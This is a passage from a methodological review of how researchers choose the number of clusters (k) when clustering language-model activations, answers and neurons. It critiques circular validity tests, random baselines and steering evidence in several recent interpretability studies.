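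Other detectors fail in different ways. The L-method fits one straight line to the left of the curve and another to the right, so every extra point on the flat tail pulls the second line towards the tail and tends to move the break to the right. A curvature rule divides each drop in inertia by the next one. At large k both drops are tiny, so chance can produce a huge ratio. On the single normal distribution, the number of clusters selected by this rule jumped from 3 to 21.

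The silhouette does not have this problem because its value at one k does not depend on the other values in the range. Widening the range changes the selected k only if a new candidate scores higher.

### Larger benchmarks and what they leave out

Statisticians call these scores validity indices and have compared them on far more data. Many of the comparisons follow Milligan and Cooper's *An examination of procedures for determining the number of clusters in a data set* (1985). Milligan and Cooper used hierarchical clustering to produce candidate partitions, then counted how often each of 30 indices picked the one with the right number of clusters.

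Schubert lists the silhouette among the best performers in a 2013 comparison by Arbelaitz and colleagues, along with the variance ratio and the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the width of clusters with the distance between their centres. No single index was best throughout the comparison. Most worked well on spherical clusters but failed on other shapes, according to Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022) in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*.

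Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) point out in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* that counting how often an index picks the true number of clusters is a crude test. In one of their examples, the data have four true clusters, but k-means finds a better partition with three centres than with four. An index that prefers the better partition then counts as wrong. Their benchmark covers 26 indices, eight clustering algorithms and 16,177 data sets that vary in dimension, overlap, noise, and the shape, size and density of the clusters. They check whether an index ranks all the candidate partitions sensibly, as well as whether it picks the best one.

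In one illustration, the true partition scored best on both the silhouette and the Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between clusters by the width of the widest one. Across all the candidate partitions, however, the silhouette had a correlation of 0.77 with a measure of agreement with the truth, and the Dunn index only 0.04. If the algorithm had not produced the true partition, the candidate with the best silhouette would have scored nearly 0.9 on that measure, and the one with the best Dunn index below 0.6. The silhouette can therefore be a useful guide when good clusters exist, even if the candidates don't include the ideal partition.

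High correlations can also mislead. Simpson and colleagues show an index with a correlation of 0.93 that mostly just moved in one direction as k increased, which happened to match quality for the particular candidates being compared. Validating a new score for behaviour taxonomies by correlating it with a trusted one could mislead in the same way, since both scores might only be tracking the number of categories.

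In a harsher test, Gagolewski and colleagues fixed k at the number that experts had given for each of 62 data sets, then searched for the partition that maximised each of 52 indices. The search started from dozens of candidates, including the experts' own partition, and moved one point at a time to another cluster. If it left the experts' partition for something quite different, the index had given a higher score to a grouping that experts would reject. This happened often, and the silhouette was among the indices that the team advised against maximising. Maximising a variant that averages the silhouette by cluster tended to put nearly all the points into one cluster and the rest into tiny ones, which recalls Rousseeuw's warning about outliers.

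This result is weaker evidence against the silhouette than it might seem, because many of the data sets contain deliberately awkward shapes, such as rings and spirals, and researchers rarely search over all possible partitions. They usually generate a few with k-means and use the silhouette to choose among them. Gagolewski and colleagues accept that some indices may still be useful for that.

The experts did not always agree on k either. Thirteen of the 62 data sets had more than one accepted partition, and in 11 of those the partitions had different numbers of clusters. One set had accepted partitions with 8, 9 and 15 clusters. For some data sets, no algorithm could recover the labels. On a set of sonar readings, the best agreement with the labels was 0.036, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A division can be real and important to people without forming clusters in the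 measurements, and the same could be true of a model's behaviours.

The main weakness of these benchmarks for a behaviour taxonomy is that they seldom include data without clusters. Arbelaitz and colleagues used between 2 and 8 clusters per data set, and every set in the collection that Gagolewski and colleagues used has at least two. Good performance on such data shows that an index can choose k when clusters are known to exist. It doesn't show the index's false-positive rate on data without clusters, which we would need to know before treating a high silhouette as evidence of clusters.

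### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

A significance test comparing the points in two clusters is almost certain to find a difference, because the algorithm grouped the points to make the clusters different. Even p < 0.001 is therefore little evidence that the division is real.

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) give the simplest example in *Post-clustering difference testing*. They drew 200 points from one normal distribution, split them into two clusters, and used a t-test to check whether the clusters' averages differed by more than chance would explain. They repeated this 2,000 times. Because the data had no real clusters, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% of them below 0.05, but they were far too small.

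We can estimate how far off the test is. If the cut falls at the mean, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the spread within each half is only 0.6. With 100 points in each half,

t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(2/100)) ≈ 19

whereas a value of about 2 normally counts as significant. The false-positive rate is therefore practically 100%. And because t grows with the square root of the sample size, collecting more data makes the false result look stronger.

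Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed the same effect by dividing two-dimensional noise into three clusters. They plotted the p-values from 2,000 simulated data sets instead of giving a single error rate, and described the ordinary test as "extremely anti-conservative", meaning it rejects the null hypothesis far too often. They also used real data, sorting 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three clusters by gene activity. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, although as far as anyone knows the cells are all of one kind.

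Splitting the sample, so that clusters are found in one half of the data and tested on the other, does not solve this problem. The points in the second half need cluster labels before they can be compared, and those labels depend on where the points lie. If the boundary found in the first half is at zero, the second half is divided into points below zero and points above it, and those two groups differ by construction. Gao and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the test still fails badly.

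Their solution, called selective inference, changes what the observed difference is compared with. An ordinary test asks how often chance would put two groups this far apart. The selective test considers only the cases in which the algorithm would have produced these same two clusters. It works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the averages of the two clusters.
2. Slide the clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their averages, leaving everything else unchanged, and rerun the clustering at each distance.
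3. Record the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
4. Among those distances only, calculate how likely one at least as large as the observed distance would be if the true averages were equal.

In one example, the observed distance is 4, and the clustering would be the same at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is the chance of a distance above 4 divided by the chance of one above 2.8. An ordinary test would use only the chance of a distance above 4, which would make the observed distance look much more surprising than it is. If the data are normal with known variance, the selective test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5% at the usual threshold.

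For the T cells, the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types, where the clusters almost exactly matched the types, the p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷. So the correction can still detect real differences, although it can miss some. When Gao and colleagues clustered measurements of penguins, three of the five pairs whose clusters contained different species had p-values above 0.05.

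Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the method to k-means. They simulated 3,000 data sets of pure noise at each of several dimensions from 2 to 100 and split each data set into three clusters. The ordinary test had an inflated error rate at every dimension, while the selective test did not. They also split 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six clusters. The ordinary p-values were extremely small for every pair of clusters. Most of the selective p-values were not small, and those that were generally belonged to pairs whose average images looked quite different.

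That last result points to a limit of selective tests, which check whether two clusters have different averages, not whether there is a gap between them. The model behind the test treats each point as a true position plus random noise. If the true positions are spread smoothly along a line, the two halves of the line have different averages, so the test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the averages are equal, even though there are no separate groups. Handwritten zeros may well vary like this, from narrow to round. A significant result is therefore good evidence that the points don't all share one true position, but much weaker evidence that they fall into distinct kinds.

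Another test from Hivert and colleagues comes closer to the question by checking whether a variable's values have more than one peak across the two clusters or form a continuum. Points spread evenly along a line have no second peak, so they should not pass, however different the two halves of the line are.

### A hallucination taxonomy with 40 clusters

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) proposes three types of hallucination, or fluent but false output from a language model. In "center-drift", weak context leads the model to produce common, generic words. In "wrong-well convergence", the model produces text on a coherent but inappropriate topic. In a "coverage gap", the prompt requires a combination of meanings that was missing from training. Each type corresponds to a region of the model's embedding space, defined by how close a token is to the cluster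 centres and by measures such as the length of its vector.

The clusters come from the input embeddings of 11 fairly small models, including BERT and GPT-2. An input embedding is the vector a model stores for each token in its vocabulary, before any context affects it. Korun kept between 6,322 and 30,932 whole-word tokens per model and clustered them using a version of k-means, with k fixed at 40.

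The taxonomy requires these clusters to be real, and Korun tests this with a statistic called β. For each token, β is the token's similarity to the centre of its own cluster minus its average similarity to the other 39 centres. Averaged over all the models, the two similarities were 0.50 and 0.29. β was significantly above zero in all 11 models (t-test on the cluster averages, p < 0.001 for each). Korun interprets a positive β as showing that "the clusters are real, not artifacts of k-means".

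The test cannot show this, because k-means assigns each token to its nearest centre, which more or less ensures that tokens are closer to their own centre than to the average of the others. The guarantee is not quite strict, since k-means uses straight-line distance and β uses the angle between vectors, but the two usually agree. The same data are used to form the clusters and to test them, as in the t-test on a split normal distribution.

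For example, points spread evenly around a circle have no clusters, but the circle can still be cut into 40 equal arcs. Each point then has a similarity of about 1 to the centre of its own arc and an average similarity slightly below 0 to the other centres. So β is about 1.02 in every arc, nearly four times the highest value that Korun found in any model, 0.276.

A circle is an easy case because it has only two dimensions. Most of the models use 768, where a token's vector points in a rather different direction from even its own cluster's centre. By a rough calculation, k-means with 40 centres would give a β of just under 0.1 on a perfectly round normal cloud in 768 dimensions. Of the six models of that size, DistilBERT scored lowest, at 0.111, which is barely above that, and the highest score was 0.253. These scores suggest that the embeddings don't form a perfectly round cloud, as expected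 for vectors that encode meaning, but a stretched cloud without any gaps could also have a high β.

Korun also tried a version of β that compares tokens with each other instead of with the centres. It was weaker and often not significant. Korun explains this by saying that clusters hold antonyms such as "hot" and "cold", which share a topic without being similar, so the clusters are diffuse but still organised around a centre. That may be part of the explanation, but we would also expect weak similarity between members if k-means had cut a broad, continuous spread into 40 pieces, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

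Even if the 40 clusters were real, they would be groups of words, not hallucinations. Korun did not collect any hallucinations, and lists testing the proposed detector on a standard benchmark as future work. The suggested cut-offs are percentiles, such as the lowest 15% of tokens by closeness to cluster centres, so some tokens will always fall beyond each cut-off, whatever the embeddings look like.

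According to the paper's limitations section, nobody has systematically explored how sensitive the results are to the choice of 40. Trying other values would be worthwhile for the rest of the analysis, but β would almost certainly be positive at every value.

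## How published studies of language models set k

Researchers who cluster language-model data usually set k in one of three ways. Some choose a number in advance, as Korun did with 40. Some read the number from a curve of scores. Others set a different parameter that determines the number of clusters.

### Numbers chosen in advance

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) fixed k at 5 in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, which aimed to describe what activates a single neuron in a language model. Earlier methods gave each neuron one description, although many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. For each neuron, the team collected 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, turned them into vectors with a separate sentence encoder, and split the vectors into five clusters with k-means. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then described each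 cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts, with the most active words marked. The team applied the same method to the units of sparse autoencoders.

The team says that using five clusters per neuron balances readability against coverage, and that the descriptions would show if that was too many. If a neuron responds to only one concept, its five descriptions should be much alike, so the team measures their average similarity. For one neuron, Gemini mentioned units of time in almost every description, and a human annotator who had not seen them wrote "time measurements" for the same clusters.

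This check can only detect too many clusters. If a neuron responded to twelve concepts, five descriptions would have to blend some of them, and the similarity score would not reveal it. The check also works only if the descriptions are accurate, because five poor descriptions can differ from one another as much as five good ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions of a single neuron were often nearly as dissimilar as descriptions picked at random. The team takes this as a sign that the model's neurons respond to more diverse concepts, but the descriptions may differ because many of them are wrong. The average description for this model was barely better than chance at predicting what activated the neuron. Its AUC was 0.52, meaning that a text written to fit the description activated the neuron more than a random text did 52% of the time.

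The choice of k also affects how PRISM compares with older methods. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.64 for a method that writes one description per neuron. But the best of five has the advantage of five attempts, and it still scored 0.65 when Kopf and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among neurons. The real descriptions did much better than that, so they do contain information about the neurons. However, the average across all five was 0.65, about the same as for the older method's single description. Adding descriptions will tend to raise the best score even if the extra ones are random, so that score can't be used to choose k. Kopf and colleagues leave the effect of varying k to future work.

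They also sorted 300 descriptions from each model into 50 larger groups, again with a fixed k, and asked Gemini to name those groups. Where it produced no concise name, they wrote "N/A". Of the 20 randomly chosen groups they list for GPT-2 XL, four have no name, and another is called "Diverse Inquiries and Services". The naming prompt used by Venhoff and colleagues did not offer the useful option of leaving a group unnamed.

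Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, used k-means with k = 64. They first trained a small network to compress a model's activations at one layer, up to the current token, into 128 numbers that make the next 128 easy to predict. They call the result a macrostate. They recorded macrostates while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B solved mathematics problems, clustered them, and merged the clusters into 12 groups. GPT-5.4 named the clusters and groups. A reader can then follow a solution as a sequence of phases, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate answers.

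They describe 64 and 12 as "a practical operating point", with enough clusters for meaningful names and few enough groups to keep the sequence readable. Someone who wanted more detail could use more. This is close to Thorndike's administrative fiat, and they don't claim to have found the right number.

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, took k from human labels. They placed 112 language models and the questions from ten benchmarks in a shared space where their positions predict which models will answer which questions correctly. MMLU, one of the benchmarks, covers 57 subjects, so they sorted its questions into 57 clusters and compared the clusters with the subjects. Five measures of agreement were between 0.25 and 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. Questions in the same cluster often shared a subject, but most subjects were spread over several clusters.

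Using the same number on both sides makes this a reasonable comparison, but the result isn't evidence that the questions form 57 groups in the learned space. The match with human subjects could be poor whether there were 57 groups of questions, eight, or none. Another of the team's measurements suggests a smaller number. They plotted the angle between each question and the average direction of all the questions across all ten benchmarks, and the distribution had several peaks, but far fewer than ten. Groups at the same angle would overlap in this plot, so it can't give an exact count, but it doesn't support 57.

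The team also found a direction in the space that tracks how much arithmetic a question needs. A virology question about disease prevalence and a general-knowledge question about growth in Japan's GDP per person both score highly on it. Arithmetic content seems to vary by degree, so any partition of the questions has to divide a continuous range at some point.

### Numbers read from a curve

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for "algorithmic primitives", the minimal operations that a model combines when it reasons. They studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of it trained further for reasoning. One of their four tasks was the travelling salesperson problem, in which the model must find a short tour through a set of cities. In this task, a primitive might be picking the nearest unvisited city or adding up the length of a tour. The team ran k-means on the activations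 of individual tokens at layer 17 and set k to 50.

The team chose k = 50 after plotting inertia for every fifth value of k from 5 to 100 and looking for an elbow. If inertia falls in proportion to 1/k, a detector such as Kneedle would put the elbow at √(5 × 100), or about 22. Inertia often falls more slowly than that in high-dimensional data, which moves the elbow to the right, but for smooth curves of the form 1/kᵖ it gets no further than about 32 on this range. An automatic rule would therefore pick a value well below 50 on such a curve. The team calls the elbow approximate, and also considered how similar their results were at other values of k and how many primitives they wanted. Judgement probably influenced the choice at least as much as the curve did.

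In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used two curves to choose k, but the curves indicated different values for one model. The team studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, recognise a repeated stretch of a protein. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text. The team focused on attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions in the sequence, and kept those that mattered consistently for the task, 149 in ESM-3 and 102 in ESM-C.

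Before clustering, the researchers looked at examples and noticed three patterns. Some attention heads attend to a position at a fixed distance, some (known as induction heads) to the matching position in the other copy of the repeat, and some to particular amino acids. The researchers then defined nine numerical features, several of them designed to capture these patterns, and ran k-means on the features for each k from 2 to 10.

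Inertia had an elbow at k = 3 for both models, but 3 is only the second value on the grid, where even a smooth curve can seem to bend. The silhouette peaked at 3 for ESM-3 and at 2 for ESM-C, although ESM-C's value at 3 was similar. After looking at the clusters, the team chose 3 for both models because k = 2 grouped the heads that attend to amino acids with those that attend at a fixed distance.

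That is a sensible way to choose a useful partition. But the researchers chose k to preserve a distinction they had already seen, so the match between the clusters and the three patterns is not independent confirmation. Their significance test isn't either, because it compares the clusters on the same features the algorithm used to form them. The ordinary test on the memory T cells has the same flaw.

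The cluster averages are more informative. In ESM-3, the seven induction heads average 0.65 on the induction score, compared with 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two clusters. That difference is large enough to make a real gap plausible, though a plot of the individual heads would be better evidence. The case for separating the other two clusters is weaker. They average 0.99 and 0.82 on the score for attending at a fixed distance, and in ESM-C the silhouette score was slightly higher when heads of these two kinds were merged.

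### Numbers set through another parameter

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, use a method that adds and removes clusters as it runs. They sample 500 answers from a model to a single question and describe each answer in two ways. One vector represents its meaning. The other, the attribution vector, estimates how much each internal feature active on the question pushed the model towards that answer. The method then minimises

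H + β × D

where H is the entropy of the cluster sizes and D is the spread within clusters, a weighted mix of the spread in meaning and in attribution. H is 0 for one cluster and grows as clusters become more numerous and more even in size. The setting β controls how much the method will pay, in extra clusters, to reduce the spread.

Cho and colleagues write that their method, unlike k-means, "lets K emerge from optimization". But K depends heavily on the setting β. When β is close to zero, the method returns one cluster, and when β is very large, every answer gets its own. K also depends on the weight given to meaning. On the same questions, some combinations of settings gave an average entropy of 0, which means a single cluster, while others gave 2.69, the entropy of about 15 clusters of equal size.

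The method can return a single cluster, which is an advantage over the silhouette, but it doesn't check for gaps. Suppose that only meaning counts and that the answers form a single normally distributed cloud. Cutting the cloud in half raises H by ln 2 (about 0.69) and lowers D by 2/π (about 0.64) times the variance along the longest axis. The fall in D outweighs the rise in H whenever β times that variance is more than about 1.09, so a large enough β will split the cloud even though it contains no separate clusters.

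Density-based algorithms such as HDBSCAN also replace k with other settings, mainly a minimum cluster size. They come closer to testing for separated clusters, because they look for dense regions with sparser regions between them and can leave stray points unassigned. But the number of clusters still depends on the minimum size the user sets.

| Study | What the team clustered | k | Basis for the choice | Other values tried |
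|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopf and colleagues | Texts that activate one neuron | 5 | Readability and coverage | None |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Macrostates, one per token | 64, merged into 12 | Readability | 32 and 128 |
| Yao and colleagues | Benchmark questions | 57 | Number of MMLU subjects | Several |
| Lippl and colleagues | Activations, one per token | 50 | Elbow and judgement | 5 to 100 |
| Pomerants and colleagues | Attention heads | 3 | Elbow, silhouette and inspection | 2 to 10 |
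| Cho and colleagues | Answers to one question | 3, 5 or 9 in one example | Follows from β | Several values of β |

### What happens when k changes

Most of these teams tried other values of k and report that their results still held. What this shows depends on which result each team checked.

Lippl and colleagues tested how much the choice of k affected comparisons between responses. For each response, they calculated the share of tokens in each cluster, which they call its algorithmic fingerprint. They measured the distance between two fingerprints f and g as the sum, over all clusters, of (f − g)² / (f + g), and put the distances between all pairs of responses in a matrix for each k. The matrices for k = 50 and k = 100 had a correlation above 0.98, and the matrix for k = 30 was also highly correlated with both.

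This correlation supports results based on the fingerprints. For example, the team found that Phi-4's responses to the travelling salesperson problem fall into two sets, one using brute-force search and the other a random guess. That finding probably doesn't depend on using exactly 50 clusters. But the correlation isn't evidence that 50 primitives exist, because arbitrary divisions would produce it too.

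Suppose tokens lie along a line from 0 to 1 with no groups. One response's tokens are spread evenly, while another's grow denser in proportion to the distance from 0. If we cut the line into equal slices, the team's formula gives a distance between the two responses of 0.133 with two slices, 0.186 with five, and 0.197 with either 50 or 100. Once the slices are narrow, cutting them further hardly changes the distance.

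Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of clusters and measured how well the resulting 12 groups matched the published ones. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The ARI was 0.59 with k = 32 and 0.61 with k = 128. When they repeated the clustering with k = 64 and every other setting unchanged, it was also only 0.61. They treat this as the highest ARI the test could give and conclude that changing k does not measurably reduce agreement.

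That is a fair conclusion about k, but it also means that the published groups are one of several rather different groupings the same procedure can produce. Part of the variation may come from the algorithm, a fast version of k-means that went through the data only once, and a slower version might give more consistent groups. The average time the model stayed in one group was more stable, at about 9 to 12 tokens in every variant. The evidence is therefore better for slowly changing phases than for these particular 12 phases.

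Yao and colleagues report that the partial match between clusters and school subjects holds across different numbers of clusters. We would expect a match this loose to hold whether or not any of those numbers is correct.

Results from Cho and colleagues suggest that more than one number of clusters can be reasonable. They asked Qwen3-8B who sang "If God was one of us" and clustered its 500 answers at three values of β. The lowest value gave three clusters, the middle value five, and the highest nine. At the lowest value, the clusters differed mainly in style. One held answers that named a solo artist, another held answers that named a band and added some details about it, and the third held answers with plainer formatting. The artists varied widely within each of these clusters because the model was mostly making them up.

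The finer clusters partly subdivide the coarser ones. For example, the cluster of bands corresponds to two of the five later clusters, one that lists the members of a supergroup and one that describes a band's genre. The team compared the 100 most distinctive internal features of each cluster. Of all the features on either list, the band cluster shared 79% with the supergroup cluster and 65% with the genre cluster. There are therefore at least three defensible counts of the ways the model answers, and the clusterings behind them fit together as a tree, like the nested clusters that Kuroda and colleagues study.

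A tree of this kind is not evidence of natural groups, because cutting a line of evenly spaced points into halves and then quarters also produces parents and children that resemble each other. To show that a branch is real, researchers would need to find a gap between its two parts.

SAEs raise the same issue on a larger scale. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several units with narrower meanings can replace one with a broad meaning. They call this feature splitting. If the activations were made of a fixed set of basic units, we might hope that splitting would stop once the dictionary was large enough to hold them all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite earlier work which found that making dictionaries wider or sparser did not achieve this. So the dictionary size a researcher chooses may determine the level of detail without revealing a most basic level.

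The number of clusters also depends on how researchers represent the behaviour. Cho and colleagues used k-means to cluster answers by meaning, then calculated the silhouette of the same clusters using the attribution vectors. Some clusters were well separated by meaning but poorly separated by attribution, and others showed the reverse. A model can use different internal features to produce two answers with the same meaning. A claim that a model has five kinds of answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether they differ in meaning or in mechanism.

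Anyone who claims a specific number of clusters therefore needs to show that the data favour it over the alternatives. A single correct k may still exist in some cases. For example, the seven induction heads in ESM-3 may well be a distinct group at any sensible level of detail.

### Clusters as tools

Researchers have a good case for choosing k freely if they treat clusters as tools, like Thorndike's dress sizes, that only have to be useful. Ustaomeroglu and Qu make a version of this argument from physics, where the same material needs one description for studying how it flows and another for studying how it stretches. They say a summary of a model's activations should help people interpret the model, predict its behaviour or change it.

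Lippl and colleagues have a more specific standard, which is that researchers should be able to induce a primitive at the level of detail used to define it. For example, they can make Phi-4 pick the nearest city more often, but they doubt that anyone could make it do so only for the second city on the tour. By this standard, 50 clusters need no theoretical justification if interventions based on them work.

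To test this, the team made a vector for each cluster by averaging the output of selected attention heads over its tokens. They then steered the model by adding each vector to its activations while it worked on the travelling salesperson problem. They tried several layers and strengths and reported each vector's largest effect, then repeated the test using the same layer and strength for every vector.

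| Vector | What the team measured | Best setting | Same setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of tours that go to the nearest city | +56% | +1% |
| Generate path | Number of different valid tours | +144% | +58% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first distance sum | −87% | −86% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −82% | −61% |
| Compare or verify | Comparison words | +1,104% | +31% |
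| Compare or verify 2 | Verification words | +707% | −26% |

With the best settings, each vector had its intended effect, and the strongest effect on each behaviour came from a vector with a relevant name. The effects on generating tours, computing distances and giving the final answer largely persisted at the shared setting, but the other three depended much more on the setting. The team suggests that the nearest-neighbour vector works better at a slightly earlier layer, which is plausible.

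The large increases in verification words are harder to interpret. At the setting that produced the 707% increase, the number of different valid tours fell by 98%, so the model had largely stopped proposing solutions. The team also built a second version of each vector using only the 100 words the original vector promoted most. For comparison words, this version had a larger effect than the original, at 2,459%, which suggests that the original may mostly have been making certain words more likely. The original was stronger in the other five cases, so word promotion doesn't explain all of the effects.

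These tests covered six clusters. The team also took vectors from four clusters found in competition mathematics, named "solve equation", "verification", "plan final answer" and "spatial reasoning", and added them while the model worked on the tour problem. All four vectors made the model propose more tours and choose the nearest city more often. The differently named clusters didn't have different effects on these measures, though they might still differ in other ways.

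Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered GPT-OSS-20B towards the centres of individual clusters. The model normally added the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one, but it used the formula n(n + 1)/2 when steered towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval". They couldn't make it add the numbers from 1 to 61 one by one, which suggests that steering mostly selects among methods the model might have used anyway.

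In a larger test, they steered the model towards one cluster on 33 prompts and counted signs of hesitation, checking and reinterpretation, such as "maybe" and "wait". The count rose on 30 of the prompts, compared with 20 for each of two steering methods based on an SAE. The cluster was named "spatial configuration interpretation", but the words they counted were typical of the larger group it belonged to, which was associated with resolving ambiguity. The experiment is good evidence that moving activations in this direction makes the model more hesitant, but much weaker evidence that the cluster's name or boundaries are right.

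Steering would work even without separated clusters. Suppose hesitation varies smoothly across a model's activations and k-means cuts that range into five slices. The centre of the most hesitant slice lies further in the direction of hesitation than the average activation, so pushing the model towards it should increase hesitation. Steering should still work with ten slices, and the push might even be stronger. Successful steering can therefore show that a cluster is useful, but not that it is separate from the others or that k is correct.

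Cho and colleagues provide a better comparison because they also steered with the same number of clusters formed only by meaning. The correlation between the strength of steering and the model's shift towards a cluster's answers was between 0.20 and 0.35 with their own clusters, and between −0.13 and 0.05 with the clusters based on meaning. So for the same k, the placement of the boundaries matters a great deal. This result could still occur without gaps between the clusters, since their method groups answers with similar attribution vectors and then steers with one of those vectors.

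Clusters can therefore be defended as tools in much of this work, as long as the conclusions are about usefulness. Ustaomeroglu and Qu mostly keep to such conclusions. They say readers should treat their labels as "useful summaries rather than definitive explanations", and they use "mental state" only to mean a broad phase of computation. Their claims about prediction don't depend on k, because they predict behaviours such as sycophancy from the macrostates rather than the clusters.

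Pomerants and colleagues call k = 3 "optimal" only for ESM-3, where inertia and the silhouette both indicated it. For ESM-C, they acknowledge that the silhouette was ambiguous and that they also inspected the clusters to choose k. The exact number matters little, because they had seen the three attention patterns before they clustered the heads and could still describe them if some heads fell in between.

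Kopf and colleagues give each neuron five descriptions, which may well be more useful to a reader than one. But they also conclude that individual features encode a highly diverse set of concepts, which is a claim about the network. To support it, they would need to show that the diversity persists at other values of k and among descriptions that predict activation well.

Yao and colleagues also draw a conclusion about the models, writing that the model "forms a subject taxonomy" unlike the one in school curricula. Their clusters show that questions close together in the learned space often come from different subjects. But for the models to have their own taxonomy, the space itself would need to have divisions, and k-means would have produced 57 clusters even if it had none. The questions' positions also depend partly on a separate text encoder, not only on the models' answers.

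*AlgoTrace* describes a primitive as a "minimal" operation, so a cluster should count as one only if it can't be divided into smaller operations that researchers could also induce. Lippl and colleagues acknowledge that the number of clusters affects how fine-grained their primitives are, and that some might break down further. To test this by their own standard, they could split the nearest-neighbour cluster in two, make a vector from each half, and see whether the two vectors change the model's behaviour in different ways.

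## Comparisons with random baselines

Some researchers judge their clusters by comparing them with a random baseline. They can randomise the labels, the data or the network itself. Random labels take the least compute but are the weakest baseline, because k-means would score better than they do on almost any data.

### Forty wins against random partitions

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models organise mathematics by topic, such as algebra or geometry, or by approach, such as working through every case. They tested eight open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,800 problems from five sources, ranging from computer-generated exercises to competition questions.

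Each model wrote its own solutions. The team then fed each problem and its solution back through the model and recorded three numbers for each component of the network. Two measure the average size of the component's activations over the solution, and the third multiplies that size by how sensitive the model's predictions are to the component's parameters. Together, these numbers form the solution's signature. For each of the 40 model-source pairs, the team scaled the signatures to the same length, reduced them to 20 dimensions, scaled them again, and ran k-means for every k from 5 to 12. They kept the k with the highest silhouette score.

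This produced 225 clusters. The silhouette averaged 0.204 over the 40 pairings and ranged from 0.123 to 0.323. At least half of the pairings fell below 0.25, which Kaufman and Rousseeuw would label as no substantial structure. The team relied instead on comparing each pairing's real partition with 200 random partitions that had the same cluster sizes. In every pairing, the real partition had a higher silhouette than all 200, which gives the lowest p-value the test allows, 1/201. They conclude that "the clusters are real".

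K-means would pass this test on data without clusters too. It groups each point with its neighbours, which tends to raise the silhouette. A random partition scatters those neighbours over all the groups, so every group is at about the same average distance from any point. The silhouette compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The smallest of several nearly equal averages tends to be a little below the average for the point's own group, so random partitions score slightly below zero. If we assign 1,000 points on an evenly filled line to five groups at random, the expected silhouette is about −0.04. K-means scores 0.56 on the same line, so it would beat all 200 random partitions and get the same p-value of 1/201. It should pass even on a round normal cloud in 20 dimensions, where it scores only a few hundredths.

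The test rejects the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the points' positions, but that hypothesis was false from the start because k-means assigned the labels using those positions. The team matched the cluster sizes to rule out effects of imbalance, which doesn't fix this problem.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar baseline. An algorithm groups SAE units whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional plane, and the paper then checks each group's geometry. Thirteen groups went on to detailed validation, whereas only three random groups of matching sizes passed the check. The paper treats this difference as consistent with genuine low-dimensional structure. But the algorithm searched for groups that lie close to a low-dimensional plane, so we would expect its groups to pass more often even if the directions were random. Running the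 same algorithm on random directions would be a fairer comparison.

### Where k landed

Goudarzi and colleagues report the total number of clusters for each source across eight models. Each model-source pairing had to have at least five clusters, so the totals show how often the selection rule gave the minimum k.

| Source | Clusters over eight models | Pairings with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 40 | All 8 |
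| MathQA | 42 | At least 6 |
| GSM8K | 43 | At least 5 |
| NuminaMath | 46 | At least 2 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 54 | Unknown |

The eight models have 40 clusters in total on MATH, and the minimum is five per model, so each must have had exactly five. The MathQA total is two above the minimum, so at most two models had more than five. Overall, the totals imply that between 21 and 35 of the 40 model-dataset pairings ended at k = 5.

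When the best score falls at the edge of the range searched, a value of k outside that range might have scored higher. For points spread evenly along a line, the silhouette score falls steadily from k = 2, so a search from 5 to 12 would choose 5. The search could also choose 5 if the solutions formed two or three well-separated groups. Trying k = 2, 3 and 4 would be easy and would show whether a coarser division scores higher, though not whether one group is enough.

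Whether a silhouette score of 0.2 is high for a single cloud depends on the cloud's shape. The team scaled each signature as a whole instead of scaling each component separately, so components with large activations probably dominate. That would stretch the cloud and raise its score.

### Judges and requested approaches

The study's other evidence is much better. Two language models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest to each cluster's centre and either named a shared approach or answered that there was none. A cluster counted as coherent only if at least four of the five solutions followed the named approach and the name was more than a general phrase or a repeat of the topic. Claude judged 82% of the clusters coherent and GPT-5.4 judged 77%. For comparison, the judges also read 80 sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters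 in the same pairing, and found only 6% and 11% of these coherent.

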